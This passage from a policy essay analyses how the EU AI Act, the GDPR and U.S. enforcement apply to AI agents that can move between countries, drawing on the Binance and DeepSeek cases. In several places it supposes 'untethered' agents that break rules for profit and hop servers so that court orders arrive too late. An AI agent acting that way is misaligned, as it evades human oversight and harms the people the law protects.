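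Location still matters under some European rules that seem to depend only on where the customer is. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, point out that it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. A developer could therefore train a model abroad, where that law may not apply, and still sell it in Europe.

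Courts may not accept arguments based on server location, however. When people in Illinois sued Google under the state's biometric privacy law, the company argued that the conduct had taken place on remote servers. According to Yew and colleagues, the judge refused to dismiss the case because people had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

### The EU AI Act and output used in Europe

The AI Act is a good test of a rule about effects because its drafters expected companies to try to avoid it from abroad. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers both systems on the EU market and systems whose output people use in the EU. If the claims agent moved to Singapore and kept sending decisions to French insurers, the Act would still apply.

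The Act's duties are fairly light for this agent. Most of them apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes pricing life and health insurance but probably not settling motor claims. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. If the claims agent did count as high-risk and had to pay that much, the cost spread over five years would be €80,000 a year, far less than the €400,000 a year it would lose by giving up Europe.

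It is cheaper to keep the customers and argue that the Act doesn't apply. Yew and colleagues describe several ways to do this within the letter of the law. In one, the AI runs outside the EU and gives its output to a person there, who makes the decision that affects Europeans. The provider can then argue that Europeans are subject to a human decision rather than the output of an AI system.

Suppose the claims agent's owner hires people in Singapore to approve its offers. Spending one minute on each of 50,000 claims a year would take about 830 hours, roughly half of one job. But a court could easily find that staff who spend only a minute on a claim are just passing on the agent's decision. An explanatory passage in the Act extends its coverage to output that a foreign provider intends for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. If the staff spent five minutes on each claim, the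 owner would need about two and a half people at €40,000 each. That would cost €100,000 a year, as much as complying with the rules the owner was trying to avoid.

The EU may still have trouble punishing a provider with no money or staff in Europe. The Act partly addresses this by requiring foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, and by placing duties on European businesses that use those systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts the EU, which treats an AI system as a product and requires checks before sale, with the United States, which mostly acts against bad conduct afterwards. The EU's approach works better against a provider with nothing to seize, because an authority can keep its product off the market without having to collect a fine.

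### Binance and the missing headquarters

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance tried to avoid having any location. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, maintained that its headquarters were wherever he was. A statement published by the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, called this a deliberate attempt to limit jurisdiction.

The attempt failed because Binance's duties came from serving American customers. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Zhao also pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive, and Binance accepted an independent monitor for three years.

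Binance announced in 2019 that it would block American customers, but it then helped its largest ones stay by getting them to open new accounts in the names of offshore entities. Its American users brought in more than $1.6 billion in profit between August 2017 and October 2022, so its access loss from actually leaving the market would have been about $310 million a year.

The penalty was about 2.7 times this profit. If Binance had known the amount in advance, it would have expected to profit from breaking the law only if it thought the chance of punishment was below about 37 percent. A company that had operated for two or three years without punishment could well have thought the chance was that low.

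The United States was able to penalize Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, partly because they cooperated. Zhao, a Canadian citizen, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and flew to Seattle to plead guilty. Binance had good reason to settle because it needed banks and customers that deal in dollars. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, so some of the consequences also depended on who was in office.

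An owned agent could also claim to have no location, and would probably fare no better. An untethered agent would have no founder for the government to charge or negotiate a settlement with, but the government could still threaten the agent's customers and payment companies.

### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's dispute with DeepSeek shows what happens when a model's weights are already public. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and offered the model through a website and an app. Eight days later, the Italian data-protection authority gave the company 20 days to explain how it used personal data (Garante privacy, *AI*, 2025).

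DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that EU data-protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. The authority rejected this answer on 30 January. According to its order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), Italians could still open the website, and those with accounts could still log in. Because DeepSeek offered its service to people in Italy, the GDPR applied, and the authority ordered it to stop processing their data immediately.

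The order had no effect on the published weights. Microsoft had added R1 to its cloud catalog the day before, according to its announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). The German company Aleph Alpha soon offered DeepSeek's models too. An Italian business could also download R1 and run it on its own server. DeepSeek later published an updated version while several European authorities were examining its data practices, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek updates its R1 AI model*.

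This was only partly a failure of enforcement. One of the authority's complaints was that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, which doesn't apply to somebody who runs R1 on a server in Milan, because they send DeepSeek nothing. CSIS's *DeepSeek* predicted that any wider European restriction would apply to every company offering the model, including Microsoft. The Italian order doesn't support that reading, because it names two DeepSeek companies and covers only their service. If Italy had objected to what the model could do, it would have had to act against everyone who had a copy, which would have been much harder.

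DeepSeek soon cooperated with a different Italian authority, which enforces consumer law. In April 2025 that authority began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers could be false. DeepSeek attended a hearing that September and offered binding commitments. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) reports that the company agreed to add permanent warnings in Italian and invest in reducing false answers. If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, it faces fines of up to €10 million, and repeated breaches could lead to a suspension of its business for up to 30 days, according to PPC Land (2026).

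DeepSeek had denied being in the Italian market, but it accepted Italian rules for its service there. The warnings were easy to add, so this is weak evidence that DeepSeek would accept a burdensome rule. The case also suggests that Italians could still use the service many months after the data-protection order.

A claims agent running its own copy of R1 could have kept working throughout the dispute, but it would still have had to follow the GDPR when handling drivers' data.

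### Which enforcers could hold on to agents

An enforcer with a large market has the most control over owned agents, followed by one that hosts most of the world's computing. A small state with neither has the least.

The large market comes first because its customers don't move when an agent does. The EU hosts much less AI computing than the United States, but an owner with 400 a year in European business would accept almost any rule that cost less than that. OpenAI, for example, cut off ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 after an order from the data-protection authority, then changed its privacy notices and came back.

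The power to deny computing is less precise. If many agents tried to leave the United States, a shortage of chips abroad would keep most of them there, but not necessarily the ones the government cared about. The claims agent uses about a thirtieth of a server, which might cost €5,000 a year. If chip rents abroad doubled, leaving would cost it only €5,000 more, so it would still gain by leaving to avoid a €100,000 rule that depended on where it ran. The agents that stayed would be those for which computing was a large expense, such as agents that spend days on poorly paid work. This power also weakens as companies build new data centers, while the customers stay where they are.

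A small state has little influence over an owner when it can only threaten access to its own customers. Suppose Ireland set its own rule for anyone serving Irish customers, and those customers brought the owner 10 a year. The owner would drop them once complying cost more than 10 a year. But Ireland would still have authority over the owner's home, bank account and server in Dublin. It also has far more influence when it applies an EU rule, because breaking one can endanger the owner's business in all 27 member states.

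The jurisdiction that hosts most computing has more leverage over untethered agents than the one with a large market, because such an agent may have no customers to lose but always needs a machine to run on. This leverage is limited, since the agent needs only one careless provider elsewhere.

The United States has a large market and most of the world's computing power, and its banks and chip designers give it influence well beyond its borders. If any government could bind AI agents on its own, it would be the US government. China also has a large market, but a much smaller share of the computing power.

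### Agents that move faster than courts

The comparison so far assumes that an enforcer can act before it is too late, which may be wrong for agents. The claims agent's operator could move it to another country within a day, whereas the Italian consumer case against DeepSeek took eight and a half months from opening to decision. Binance settled six years after it began trading.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervision after the fact no longer manages risk once AI acts without human approval. An agent chooses its own methods and can recruit other agents, so the business using it may not learn of a problem until the harm has happened. Regulators usually assume that the business can foresee and control what might go wrong. Reed and colleagues want regulators to get involved earlier, and to give responsibilities to developers and other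 suppliers as well as the business that uses the agent.

Delay helps an agent more if it has no owner the authorities can reach. Suppose the claims agent earns €1,000 a day by breaking a rule, and the authorities take 258 days to decide, as they did with DeepSeek. By then the agent has earned €258,000. If the Dublin firm owns the agent, a court can take this money and add a fine, so the delay mostly postpones the cost. If the agent is untethered and changes servers every month, a court order against one host will arrive after the agent has left, and it can keep the money.

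Authorities can move quickly when one company controls what they want to stop. Italy issued its order two days after first writing to DeepSeek, and the American government cut off Fable 5 in an evening. Authorities can also direct orders at businesses that don't move. An order forbidding French insurers to use a certain agent works however often the agent changes servers, as long as the insurers can recognize it.

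Nussbaum expects governments to enlist large technology companies as they have enlisted banks against money laundering, and warns that the effort "may not work very well". Banks check customers and report suspicious payments, but plenty of criminal money still gets through.

Checks before an agent enters a market avoid the race, but they can miss later changes to the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly relies on a system's risks staying fairly stable after release. An owner could pass the checks with one model and switch to another the same day. The Act would probably treat a large enough change as a new system and require new checks, but an authority would first have to notice it.

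Speed therefore strengthens the claim about agents for untethered agents that do harm quickly, such as those committing fraud. It barely strengthens the claim for agents whose owners plan to be in business next year.

### Threatening to leave

A rule can weaken even if no agent leaves. *AI regulation* models a government that first decides whether to regulate, and companies that then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can respond by leaving the market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold use the model to show that countries can end up with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal, depending on how much each choice burdens the government and the companies.

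A government that can foresee withdrawal may soften its rules to prevent it. The model has no figures, but suppose a country's rules cost a business 100 a year, and leaving would cost it 60 a year in lost profit. Including that lost profit, leaving costs 90 in total if people do the work, but only 61 if an agent does. To keep the business, the government has to reduce the cost of its rules to 90 in the first case and 61 in the second. The agent stays where it is, but its owner pays 29 less than the human firm would.

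This is a serious point in favor of the claim, because counting departures would miss it. Only a few companies left Delaware before it changed its law. Industry groups routinely warn of departures. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, by ACT, a trade group for app developers, argues that capital and talent would go elsewhere if American lawmakers copied Europe's approach to digital markets.

A business's threat to leave can work even if it is a bluff. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the business would leave. The country would then lose 150 in taxes, jobs and services, while softening the rule would mean a loss of 40 in public protection. Keeping the rule has an expected loss of 45, which is more than 40, so the government gives in, although the business would probably have stayed.

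But a country usually has less to lose when an agent leaves than when a firm does. A firm that employs forty people can warn that forty jobs will go, whereas the owner of an agent that does the same work can warn of little more than some lost tax. If the country stood to lose only 20, its expected loss from standing firm would be 6, and the government would keep the rule. An untethered agent that paid no tax could hardly threaten anyone by leaving. Because agents are cheap to copy, a threat to leave is more believable, but the government has less reason to care about it once agents have replaced staff. Owners of large data centers, or developers whose models many local businesses need, are in a much stronger position.

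Evidence from AI regulation is suggestive. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta have delayed or avoided launching AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They also contend that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the GDPR. If they are right, a small state that depends on a few companies can weaken a rule backed by the whole European market. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, sees growing reluctance in the EU to regulate. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems fits this account, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late.

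Governments can weaken the threat by acting together. Suppose three countries each have customers worth 60 a year to an agent's owner, and each sets its own rule costing 100. The owner would leave all three, one after another. If the three agreed on a single rule and set of checks costing 100 in total, leaving would mean losing 180, and the owner would comply. *AI regulation* predicts pressure for such agreements among countries with similar interests. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that these agreements will spread widely, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and want their own rules for computing and training data.
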